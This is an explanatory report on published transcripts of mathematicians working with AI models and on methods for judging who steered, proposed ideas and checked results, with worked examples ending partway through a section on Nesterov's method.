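# What published human-AI research transcripts show about who does the intellectual work

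## What is a research transcript, and which ones have been published?

A research transcript is the full sequence of messages between a person and an AI model during a piece of research. Mathematicians and some natural scientists now publish such transcripts alongside their results. Others publish only the instructions they typed, the model's raw answers, or a summary of the exchange. In this report, *record* means any of these, from a complete transcript to a page of recollections.

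People want the records because AI models now contribute to results that matter. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By November 2026, the list of AI results in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Other people can verify a proof like that, but it doesn't show who chose the problem and the line of attack (steering), who had the ideas, or who made sure they were right (checking). Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, faced this question after a proof idea came up in a chat with a version of Google's Gemini. "Who is that idea due to?" he asked in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?"

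### The terms

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces new text in short pieces called tokens. A prompt is whatever a person or another program sends to the model. In a chat, the model's next answer depends on the conversation so far, so a bad assumption in the third message can still cause errors in the thirtieth.

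Recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, sometimes at great length. Users often see only a summary of it, so their transcripts lack the full reasoning, which a curious reader would look for first.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and takes many steps without a new human message. Liu's short definition is "agent = model + harness", where the harness is the ordinary software around the model. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes agents that work on a research plan for hours or days while a person checks in occasionally. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia went through 700 open problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Because a single human message can be followed by a very large amount of machine text, "conversation" is a poor description of work with an agent.

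Lean is a proof assistant. Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in its formal language, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Formalization means rewriting an ordinary statement and its proof in such a language. The kernel applies the same checks no matter who wrote the proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the sentence in the paper, so a person still has to read the formal statement. Liu notes that critics raised this point about a proof on the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released with a Lean certificate in September 2026.

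### Why a finished paper is not enough

Complaints that papers leave out how researchers reached their results are much older than language models. In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar, director of Britain's National Institute for Medical Research, gave a radio talk on the subject. The BBC (1964) repeated it the following January to open a series of "scientific case-histories". In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) charged that the paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he accused nobody of faking data.

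A standard biology paper has an introduction, a review of previous work, methods, results and a discussion. In the results section, the author has to pretend to have gathered facts without any preconceptions, and may interpret them only in the discussion. Medawar blamed this convention on John Stuart Mill's picture of science, in which scientists begin with unprejudiced observation and derive general laws from it. He rejected that picture for three reasons. Nobody observes without expectations. Mill treated finding an idea and proving it as one act, when they are separate. And no collection of facts can establish with certainty a generalization that goes beyond them. Real research starts from a guess, which scientists use to decide which experiments are worth running and which observations count. Medawar wanted papers to begin with the discussion, and wanted scientists to stop being ashamed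 of guessing.

Medawar made an exception for deduction, where deriving a theorem from axioms both uncovers it and proves it. That exception looks too generous for mathematics as people practise it. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when certain polynomial maps can be reversed. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample a few lines long, found with the model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and reported the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The formula was a complete disproof, but it gave a reader almost no idea how anyone would come to write it down. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the bare formula "appears like a massive miracle", and he had to build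 a geometric explanation of why it works.

### Polymath, the all-human precedent

Mathematicians had already run one large experiment in recording how a proof is found. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers of Cambridge asked on a blog whether its readers could solve a hard problem together in the public comments. He wanted an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof relied on advanced tools from other fields. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* explains the theorem through a game of solitaire tic-tac-toe that the player tries to lose. On a board with enough dimensions, a line of X's soon becomes unavoidable.

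The project, Polymath1, had an unusual rule that participants should not go off and calculate on paper, because "we should all display our thought processes", as Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, quotes it. People did not follow the rule strictly, but it made public a good deal of thinking that would normally have stayed in a notebook. On 10 March Gowers announced that the group had very probably proved the full theorem, though its original target was a special case.

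Counts of who contributed to the Polymath project differ, though they all describe the same public threads. Gowers and Michael Nielsen counted 27 people and about 800 substantive comments over 37 days, in a *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, had earlier counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments over seven weeks, and 23 people with notable contributions. Scientific American reported that six professionals did most of the work. Even when the messages are public, a reader has to decide what counts as a contribution before counting anything, and the same problem arises with every AI transcript.

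The group signed its papers "D.H.J. Polymath" and linked to the working record, leaving readers to work out who deserved credit. Gowers thought this record might be "the first fully documented account" of how people solved a serious research problem, including the dead ends. A later project in the same format, Polymath5, contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem, according to SciLogs' *Doing maths on the internet*.

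Barany, who studied the threads as a sociologist, was more cautious about how complete the documentation was. Participants had edited and removed posts, the blog's timestamps were sometimes wrong, and a reader who knows the outcome can never fully recover what a comment meant when it was written. Chat logs have the same problems, and a worse one is that they may record less of the thinking. Gowers at least asked everyone to think in public, but nobody asks this of a mathematician alone with a chat window, and the model's chain of thought may reach the user only as a summary.

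### MathConverse, 2023

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first systematic collection of mathematical conversations with language models. The team built a chat platform called CheckMate and recruited people ranging from undergraduates to professors of mathematics. The participants tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from three OpenAI models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which one was answering. They gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and helpfulness, and afterwards ranked the models as assistants. The team released 261 rated interactions under the name MathConverse. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in June 2024.

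People preferred GPT-4. Their ratings for correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated (0.83), with some exceptions. One GPT-4 answer got a 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and a 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the right theorem. Other answers were entirely correct but so long-winded that people found them only moderately useful.

The team also found that in more than 90% of opening messages, users asked for a definition, asked a general question about the area, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for a single step. From the second message on, they began to correct the model and ask why it had done something. Users with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often broke it up. Some conversations turned into what the team called "frustration cycles", in which the user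 pointed out an error and the model apologized and then repeated it, until the user gave up.

MathConverse is now out of date as a measure of what models can do. William Hart, one of three experts who contributed longer case studies, found GPT-4 held back by "high school algebra". Gowers, another of the three, complained that it would produce an example first and invent the justification afterwards. In May 2026, Gowers wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of an OpenAI model's result in geometry, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

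Before each problem, participants said how confident they were of solving it alone, and some who had little confidence later rated a wrong answer as completely correct. This finding is less dated, because the mistake is the reader's and a stronger model does not remove it. Such mistakes also make the dataset's ratings less reliable, since participants rated their own conversations. The sample was small, and the theorems came from the undergraduate curriculum, so the chats resemble tutoring more than research.

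### What the newer records contain

The newer records deal with open problems, and they keep very different amounts of the route.

A shared chat link preserves the most of a conversation for the least effort. The user makes the conversation public, and anyone can read the prompts and answers in order. Tao did this in July 2026 with a ChatGPT conversation about the Jacobian counterexample. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, lukebuehler, admired its "short pointed questions", a description readers can check against the chat. The chat behind a number theory proof is also public, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits that proof to Liam Price and ChatGPT Pro. *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues, 2026) draws on seven shared threads. Readers can use a shared chat to establish who first mentioned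 an idea in that conversation, but not whether the idea was new to the person who typed it or whether other conversations came before. The person who made the link can also take it down.

An exported file is more durable, and its author can say what is missing. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (Mizuno, 2026) includes all 52 rounds of visible messages from a six-day ChatGPT session, in the original Japanese, along with the script that extracted them. Mizuno notes that the file contains none of the model's hidden reasoning. Other sessions on the same account touched related problems, two of them ran in parallel for part of the time, and ChatGPT may have carried information between sessions through its memory of the account. Few authors are this explicit, and without such a list a reader could easily mistake the 52 rounds for the complete record.

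Some researchers publish prompts, code and raw outputs so that others can repeat the procedure. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on ten research-level questions, prints the exact prompt and reasoning setting for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The prompt gives the whole problem and tells the model to work very hard and not return without a complete proof, which is roughly what the novices did in MathConverse. The organizers also provide the source code for Momus, a Princeton system. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent runs, seven of which produced correct proofs, and counts the reasoning tokens used in each. Raw outputs also preserve errors that a polished write-up would omit. The Momus team found signs of software faults in at least four calls, partly because stray "Disclaimer" statements had appeared in the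 answers. Readers usually cannot see how many earlier versions of a prompt someone tried and discarded.

A human-AI interaction card is a short table, published with a result, that lists the human inputs and model outputs in order. Mizuno's paper has a similar table, with a quotation from each important prompt, a summary of the reply and a comment. The table takes minutes to read and the transcript takes hours, but the author chose which rows to include. Mizuno's readers can check the transcript to see whether that choice was fair, which they could not do with only a card.

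Edited reasoning is more entertaining but less useful as evidence. Mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to work on a question about permutations. Quanta Magazine printed a line from its reasoning in which AlphaEvolve wrote about a "Crazy Ivan" maneuver, named after a submarine trick in a Tom Clancy novel. An excerpt like this proves that the model wrote those words, but not how many other such announcements produced nothing useful.

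Accounts written after the fact depend on the narrator's memory of the process. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine how ChatGPT helped settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) presents the same case on the company's site, and Ryu has since joined OpenAI. That is no reason to disbelieve the story, but readers can't check the division of labour the way they can check the proof. Announcements can give even less detail about the process. In the post that Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, Alpöge gave the Jacobian formula and thanked "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". For the Riemann hypothesis, there is a Lean formalization of reportedly 17 million lines and a short explanatory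 note. These are excellent evidence that the proof is correct, but readers can learn very little from them about who directed the work.

Only four of the eleven records below contain the messages themselves. All eleven come from mathematics, where a chat can contain more of the work than it could in a field that needs a laboratory.

| Date | Field | Model | Kind of record | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
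| Oct 2025 | Optimization | ChatGPT | After-the-fact account | Nesterov's method converges | Quanta Magazine |
| Jan 2026 | Combinatorics | AlphaEvolve | Excerpts of reasoning | Hidden hypercubes in permutation groups | Quanta Magazine |
| Feb 2026 | Matrix theory | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Seven shared chats | Conjecture of Ran and Teng resolved | Verbeken and colleagues |
| 2026 | Number theory | ChatGPT Pro | Shared chat | Erdős problem 1196 solved | Scientific American |
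| May 2026 | Geometry | Internal OpenAI model | Proof with expert comments | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture disproved | Liu |
| June 2026 | Graph theory | GPT-5.5 Pro | Exported transcript and card-like table | Two record lower bounds | Mizuno |
| June 2026 | Several fields | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Momus and others | Exact prompt, source code | Attempts at ten research questions | *First Proof Second Batch* |
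| July 2026 | Combinatorics | GPT-5.5 Pro | Run-by-run results and token counts | Sum-product conjecture disproved | *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* |
| July 2026 | Algebraic geometry | Claude Fable 5 | Social media post with formula | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three or more dimensions | Smithsonian Magazine |
| July 2026 | Algebraic geometry | ChatGPT | Shared chat | Tao's study of the Jacobian counterexample | lukebuehler |
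| Nov 2026 | Number theory | Claude | Lean formalization and short note | Riemann hypothesis proved | Liu |

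## How can a transcript show who contributed what?

When the messages themselves are available, a reader can divide the conversation into parts and label them, much as social scientists do with interviews. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the transcript into *moves*. A move is one identifiable contribution, such as posing a problem, proposing an idea or pointing out an error. One message often contains several.
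2. Label each move by its function: posing a problem, choosing or dropping an approach, proposing an idea, deriving a consequence, checking a claim, repairing a fault, or writing up.
3. Mark who made the move.
4. Follow the move forward and note whether it survives in the final result.

Labelling by function means asking what the sender was trying to do. *Programming by Chat* (2026) used this method to analyse 11,579 sessions between software developers and AI coding assistants. Three researchers developed a list of 7 categories and 20 subcategories over four rounds. They labelled the act, such as a request, an assertion or an instruction, regardless of the message's topic or wording. They allowed several labels per message because many messages did more than one thing. Each message came with only one earlier turn of context. That is probably enough for coding requests, but in mathematics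 an idea may return many messages later, and a reader who sees only the later message may credit the wrong party.

A log shows who sent each message, but it is harder to tell who made a move when several programs are at work. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) is the log of a 48-hour attempt at the first batch of First Proof problems. A person called Joe sent the instructions, two copies of Claude worked on proofs, and OpenAI's Codex checked them and did research. The log combines Joe's prompts, Codex's output files and the notes saved with each change to the project's files, with editorial comments marking the turning points. Joe's early prompts contain no mathematics. In one, Joe remarks that the last problem wasn't so hard and suggests trying another. That suggestion is still a choosing move, and it led to a fair amount of machine work.

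An idea's survival also needs careful interpretation, because people often continue a conversation without accepting what the model has just told them. Çögenli (2026) makes this point in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, after analysing two long research conversations. A reply of "ok, next" is poor evidence of agreement, and the final paper is much better evidence.

### A worked example

*Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (Salim, 2025) includes a lightly edited chat with OpenAI's GPT-5-pro, along with a summary and comments on some of the model's mistakes. The problem starts with a strictly convex function φ, whose graph is shaped like a bowl. Adding *th*, a small multiple of another function *h*, may dent the bowl. The biconjugate (φ+*th*)\*\* is the largest convex function that fits under the dented bowl. Salim wanted to prove that, at almost every point *x*, the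 slope of the biconjugate is the slope of φ plus *t* times the slope of *h*, with an error that shrinks faster than *t*.

Salim's opening prompt and summary break down into roughly twelve moves:

| Who | Function | Move | In the final proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salim | Posing | Asks for a reference or a proof | Yes |
| Salim | Proposing | Suggests using the biconjugate in place of an earlier smoothing method | Yes |
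| Model | Deriving | Finds a quadratic lower bound for φ near *x* | Yes |
| Model | Deriving | Concludes that φ is strongly convex near *x* | No, it doesn't follow |
| Salim | Checking | Points out the mistake | No |
| Model | Proposing | Conjectures that the formula is exact for small *t*, but perhaps only at *x* itself | Yes |
| Salim | Proposing | Suggests showing that φ+*th* lies above its tangent at *x* | Yes |
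| Model | Deriving | Proves this on a small ball around *x* | Yes |
| Model | Proposing | Suggests how to extend it beyond the ball | Yes |
| Model | Deriving | Tries to prove the extension, with an inequality the wrong way round | No |
| Salim | Repairing | Proves the extension | Yes |
| Model | Deriving | Proves the slope formula in one attempt | Yes |

The model's share of the contribution depends on what is counted. Salim's opening prompt has about 100 words, and the model's reply passes 400 before its first proof is properly under way, so the model wrote at least 80% of the words in that exchange. It made seven of the twelve moves (58%) and two of the four proposals that survive in the proof (50%).

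Word count mostly measures how long-winded the model is. It gives full weight to the part of the model's first reply that, according to Salim, confused two different kinds of expansion. Counting moves is better, but it gives the reversed inequality the same weight as the key conjecture. The share of surviving ideas comes closest to what people usually mean by intellectual credit, but it doesn't credit Salim for catching the false claim about convexity. The model changed its approach only after Salim objected.

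With so few ideas, the label a reader gives one of them can also change the model's share. If a reader classes the switch to the biconjugate as choosing an approach, the model has two of the three surviving ideas instead of two of four. An idea can also survive only in part. In its first reply, the model claimed that the biconjugate equals φ+*th* on a whole ball around *x*. Salim marked this as incorrect but fixable, and the final theorem makes the same claim for the single point *x*. Salim printed in blue the ideas that "mostly came from GPT-5-pro", which acknowledges the mixed cases but doesn't show how much of each idea came from the model.

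### Do two readers agree?

Because so much depends on the labels, a second person should label the same transcript without seeing the first person's answers. The percentage of matching labels is a misleading measure of their agreement, since two people who guessed at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

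Suppose two readers decide, for 50 ideas in a paper, whether each came from the human or the model. They agree on 40, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each marks 60% of the ideas as human. By chance they would both choose "human" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both choose "model" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

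Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one party does nearly everything. If both readers mark 90% of the ideas as the model's, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 40 matches out of 50 give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Records of agents are likely to be this lopsided, so a high percentage of agreement on them is weak evidence that the readers' labels are reliable.

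Some functions are also much easier to label than others. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) covers people who consulted an AI assistant, in one case while playing Connect Four. A panel of three language models labelled their messages, and a researcher labelled 60 of them as a check. Kappa between the panel and the researcher was 0.767 overall, 0.93 for requests for a solution, and only 0.56 for questions that revealed a gap in knowledge. In a second check on 150 messages, kappa for "thinking aloud" was 0.62. The three models agreed with one another on every message, but similar models can make the same mistakes, so a person still needs to check their labels.

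Salim labelled a conversation that Salim had taken part in. This is normal for these records, and it is the strongest reason to publish the messages alongside the labels.

### Interaction cards and levels of autonomy

Few readers will label a whole transcript, and Google DeepMind has proposed a summary for those who won't. For *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) consulted a group of mathematicians, who wanted to know what the AI had done and how much the result mattered. In response, the team proposed human-AI interaction cards and a two-part grading scale.

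Each of the three published cards links to the raw prompts and outputs. One concerns Erdős problem 1051, a question about rapidly converging series. The humans gave the problem to DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which returned a correct solution. They then proved a more general version and asked another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It proposed one, with heuristic arguments but no rigorous proof. The humans generalized this further, proved the result, and found examples showing that it could not be improved.

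The card's five entries show, in order, that the model suggested the wider theorem and people then proved it. But the card has no entry for checking. It lists Aletheia's solution as "correct" without showing who established that, although human experts vetted the agent's answers to the Erdős problems. Cards can also make the work look tidier than it was. Feng and colleagues describe their interactions as clean enough for cards, yet elsewhere in the paper they call the exchange behind this one "too messy to replicate exactly". Another card shows Aletheia providing the outline of a proof about graphs. It doesn't show that the team gave the same prompt to other models and got nothing useful, which the paper reports in a footnote.

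The grading scale is modeled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A letter gives the *autonomy level*. At Level H, people produced the core mathematics and AI did minor jobs such as literature searches or routine proofs. At Level C, both made essential contributions. At Level A, AI produced the core content without essential human intervention. A number from 0 to 4 rates the result's significance, regardless of who found it.

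| Significance | Meaning | The team's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for a contest or a PhD exercise | A0: Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | A1: Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | H2: two papers; C2: two papers; A2: one paper |
| 3 | Worthy of the top five general journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark of its generation | None |

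The scheme's best feature is that it grades autonomy and importance separately, because a headline can easily conflate "AI solved it alone" with "it was important". The top two levels were empty in early 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November surely belongs in Level 4, but the published record has too little detail to show whether it is C4 or A4. Feng and colleagues deliberately made Level 2 very broad, to cover most of what professional mathematicians write without ranking them against each other.

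The letters describe where the content came from, not how much difference the AI made. If a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the model contributes no mathematics of its own, the team assigns Level H, even if the research might never have happened without the model.

*The Agentic Researcher* uses a scale that grades the working arrangement instead. Its highest level, Level 4, covers long agent runs that start from the researcher's own idea, perhaps with intuitions and failed strategies. A project could easily reach Level 4 and still be only a C on DeepMind's scale, because the person contributed an essential idea at the start.

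### Labelling the paper itself

Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, marked each paragraph of *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025) as human or AI text with a coloured bar in the margin. An appendix describes the project stage by stage, with links to example conversations.

The result concerns numbers that geometers attach to families of curves with marked points. A fixed total is divided among the points, and each division gives a number. With six points and a total of three on the simplest kind of curve, giving everything to one point yields 1, while giving one each to three points yields 6. Schmitt's theorem is that dividing the total as evenly as possible always gives the largest number. GPT-5 proved this by looking at two points at a time. As units move from one point to the other, the numbers form a symmetric sequence that never falls on the way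 to the middle, so moving a unit from the larger share to the smaller never reduces the number.

Schmitt left GPT-5's proof almost untouched and noted a wrong formula in the original output. Gemini 3 Pro produced the proof for the minimum. Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.2 formalized the combinatorial part in Lean, and Schmitt, who had never used Lean before, did not edit any of the code. The appendix also reports failures by other models on the same problem, including false counterexamples and a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

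The coloured bars show who wrote the words. On their own, they can't show which ideas came from humans and which from AI, although The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* that anyone could check this. The theorem's central guess is a good example. Schmitt chose the question while looking for a toy problem at a hackathon. During the setup, Claude Code remarked that spreading the total out seemed to give larger values. An automated search then settled on even spreads, and Schmitt, who calls this "a natural guess", stated it as a conjecture, so no colour would be right for that idea. The appendix, which describes the events in order, is much more useful than the bars. The Decoder also questioned who gets credit for writing prompts and for choosing and correcting outputs, and added that labelling every paragraph takes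 a lot of time.

Schmitt proposes that other authors include a methods section with sample prompts, visibly mark paragraphs that AI drafted, and state plainly how important the result is. Schmitt judges the theorem to be on the borderline of what merits publication.

Listing contributions by idea avoids some of the problems of listing them by paragraph. Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) worked with Co-Scientist, a Google system built on Gemini, on the mathematics paper *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues*. Their table lists 16 components of the paper and gives the AI output, its role in the paper and the human contribution for each.

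The authors also print several prompts next to excerpts from the answers. In one, they defined Chowla sets, gave a simple lower bound and asked for better bounds on how large such a set can be. The system answered that the maximum size is exactly the largest number *m* such that at least *m* elements have order greater than *m*. The authors checked the proof, changed the notation and made the formula their main structural result for groups. Readers can see from the excerpts that the system supplied the formula in response to the authors' question.

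They mention an estimate that about 80% of the useful content came from the AI, but reject it as a measurement because such figures are "necessarily subjective". They also concede that their attributions depend on how they interpreted the logs. For example, one row of the table credits a Co-Scientist run with translating the definition of a Chowla set to vector spaces. According to the same appendix, however, Aliabadi had already introduced the vector-space definition in 2025, and Co-Scientist, which could search the web, found Aliabadi's own online question about "Chowla subspaces". The printed excerpt shows that Co-Scientist produced the definition in that conversation, but not whether it worked the definition out itself or read it.

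### What words reveal about thinking

Psychologists argued about this kind of evidence long before chatbots. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers could treat people's reports of their own thinking as data if the researchers could explain how people produce those reports. In their model, people who think aloud say whatever is in their short-term memory. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) distinguished thinking aloud from describing or explaining one's thinking to someone.

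*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps of a decision, when they spoke during the task than when they reported afterwards. In other experiments, people forgot and invented a good deal when they reported later. But on some tasks, speaking while working changed how accurately people performed.

A prompt fits neither description well. It dates from the time of the work, so it can't have been improved in memory, but the sender writes it to get something out of the model and includes only what seems useful for that. Salim's suggestion about the tangent proves that Salim had the idea by the time of that message. It doesn't show where the idea came from or how many others Salim had discarded, and the absence of ideas from a person's prompts isn't evidence that they had none. The summaries and tables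 of ideas were written afterwards and have the usual weaknesses of such reports, although an author who still has the log can check their memory against it.

The model's chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud. But Ericsson and Simon's argument rests on a theory of human short-term memory, so it gives no reason to assume that a model's written reasoning reports what produced the answer.

### Would it have happened anyway?

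Even a perfectly labelled transcript shows only what happened, not what would have happened without a particular message. Suppose a mathematician types "look at the conditional probabilities" and the model's next reply contains the proof. The hint may have been decisive, or the model might have tried that approach anyway, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. To find out which is true, someone has to run the model again without the hint.

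Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, came close to doing this. Their theorem concerns a simple learning method that splits the data into three equal blocks, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. They proved that no method can guarantee an error rate that is better by more than a constant factor. Rawal had first found a longer proof, and the two wanted a shorter one. They reduced the long proof to a list of hints, gave GPT-5.5 Pro the problem with the hints, then repeatedly removed hints and tried again. Three main hints remained, including one to study certain conditional probabilities. With these, the model sometimes rediscovered versions of the main argument, and one of its attempts led to the published proof. Given the problem alone, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof.

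This is reasonable evidence that the hints mattered, but it is weaker than it first appears. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy call the test without hints informal, and they required a complete proof in that test but only a version of the main argument in the test with hints. The model may also have failed by chance. A model that can solve a problem one time in five will usually fail a single attempt, and will fail ten in a row about 11% of the time. A convincing test needs many runs with and without the hints, all judged in the same way. The hints also came from people who already had a proof and knew which ideas had worked.

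For Schmitt's theorem, by contrast, three OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) reached the same proof strategy in several evaluations with no human help along the way, so no hint during the proof can have been decisive. The problem itself still contained a large hint, because Schmitt had already worked out what to prove.

Testing what the model contributed to the person's thinking is harder still, because a person who has read the key idea can't start again without it, as a model can in an empty conversation. Çögenli's study compared two models instead. One researcher gave Claude and ChatGPT the same problem, the same 843-message body of material and the same opening prompt, and kept the two conversations separate. The work with Claude became a study of the labour people put into keeping a long project going, while the work with ChatGPT became a study of the changing state of the project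 itself. The choice of model may have caused that difference, but so may chance or the researcher's own replies as each conversation developed. With only one completed conversation per model, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

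## Who steers when an expert works with a model in conversation?

Four records, dating from September 2025 to July 2026, are detailed enough to show who steers when an expert works with a model. They support fairly well the common conclusion that the expert steers, by picking the problem, asking sharp questions and throwing out bad answers. But in at least two of the four, the model supplied the idea that made the proof work, so readers who conclude that the model only does the algebra are wrong about those cases.

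### A function for a quantum proof

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies QMA (Quantum Merlin Arthur), a class of yes-or-no problems. Merlin, who knows everything but can't be trusted, sends Arthur a quantum state as evidence, and Arthur tests it on a quantum computer. If the right answer is yes, some state passes the test with probability at least 2/3. If the right answer is no, every state passes with probability at most 1/3. Theorists know how to raise the 2/3 closer to 1, and for years they have wanted to know whether they can raise it to exactly 1.

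In June 2025 Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen reduced the shortfall to 1/exp(exp(n)), where n measures the size of the problem. That August Aaronson asked Witteveen whether any method that treats Arthur's test as a black box could do better. About a week later the two had a proof that none could. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) credits a key step in the proof to GPT5-Thinking, an OpenAI model.

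The step concerned a matrix E(θ) with N rows and N columns, where N is 2ⁿ. Each entry is a trigonometric polynomial of modest degree d in θ, a number that runs from 0 to 1. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix corresponds to Merlin's best chance of passing the test. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that this eigenvalue can't start near 0 and then spend a long time absurdly close to 1. The model suggested looking at this sum over all the eigenvalues λ:

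1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)

If there are only two eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.999, the sum is 2 + 1,000 = 1,002, so a single eigenvalue near 1 makes the sum huge. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in θ, with degrees of at most about dN, and a theorem limits how abruptly such a ratio can become huge and stay that way. The eigenvalue must therefore stay at least roughly 1/exp(dN) away from 1. Since N is exponential in n, this gives the doubly exponential bound they wanted.

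In the blog post, Aaronson recalls that the model's first answer took five minutes and was confidently wrong. Aaronson explained why, the model tried again, and within half an hour it had the function. When readers asked for the prompts, Aaronson posted all nine in the comments with a link to the full chat. The prompts give a more detailed account than the post.

The first two prompts were warm-up questions about ordinary rational functions, and Aaronson accepted the answers. In the third, Aaronson asked about the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and in the fourth tried a variation. In the fifth, Aaronson told the model that its answer contradicted Jeffery and Witteveen's result and asked who was right. In the sixth, Aaronson argued from known facts about quantum computing that the size of the matrix had to matter, which the model had ignored. In the seventh, Aaronson asked for references,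 and in the eighth complained that they all dealt with low-degree rational functions, which the largest eigenvalue is not. The model offered a rational function that worked only after that complaint. By the ninth prompt, Aaronson was the one who was confused, writing, "I don't get it. What is gamma?"

Aaronson set the goal and rejected every bound that ignored the size of the matrix, but he never suggested the function itself. The eighth prompt is a borderline case because it was an objection that also described the missing piece quite exactly, as something that would connect the largest eigenvalue to rational functions. Aaronson and Witteveen then checked the step without AI.

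Two days after the post went up, Aaronson added that the function "should have" been obvious to them, and would have been if they had known more or asked an expert. Commenters agreed, some sharply. The function is a standard tool in random matrix theory, where it is called the Stieltjes transform. Sasho Nikolov noted that other researchers had already used it for almost the same purpose, to control how close a largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Tarun Kathuria thought a model that didn't try it first was not very inspiring.

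The best idea in this record came later, from Phillip Harris, who wasn't in the conversation. He asked whether the determinant of I − E(θ) would work just as well. The determinant multiplies the terms 1 − λ together, so in the example above it is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, which is tiny, whereas the sum was huge. It is also a polynomial, which is easier to handle than a ratio of two polynomials. Aaronson believed it would simplify the argument and settle one of the paper's open problems, and he offered to make Harris a coauthor.

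An idea can be decisive for a proof without being new to mathematics, and the model's contribution still had value. Aaronson guessed that he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two to solve the problem themselves, and he has little patience with people who see an answer and say they would have thought of it. Picking the right standard tool for an unfamiliar problem is a large part of mathematicians' work.

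### Three evenings on Nesterov's method

Ernest Ryu's problem came from optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option, which can be pictured as the lowest point of a landscape. The simplest method is to keep stepping downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov showed how to descend much faster by using momentum from earlier steps. On a smooth, bowl-shaped function, the height above the lowest point after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k.

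The guarantee covers only height, though, not position. If the bowl has a flat floor, with many lowest points, the height can settle while the position keeps drifting across it. The open question was whether Nesterov's method always converges to a single point.

Ryu worked on the problem with ChatGPT for about twelve hours over three consecutive evenings. OpenAI's article on the case has enough detail to separate Ryu's choices from the model's derivations. Ryu chose the problem and a version of it that others had attempted but that might still have a short proof. This version replaces the separate steps with continuous motion, like that of a heavy ball rolling through a landscape with friction. Ryu also decided which approaches to drop and when to push the model toward a different one.

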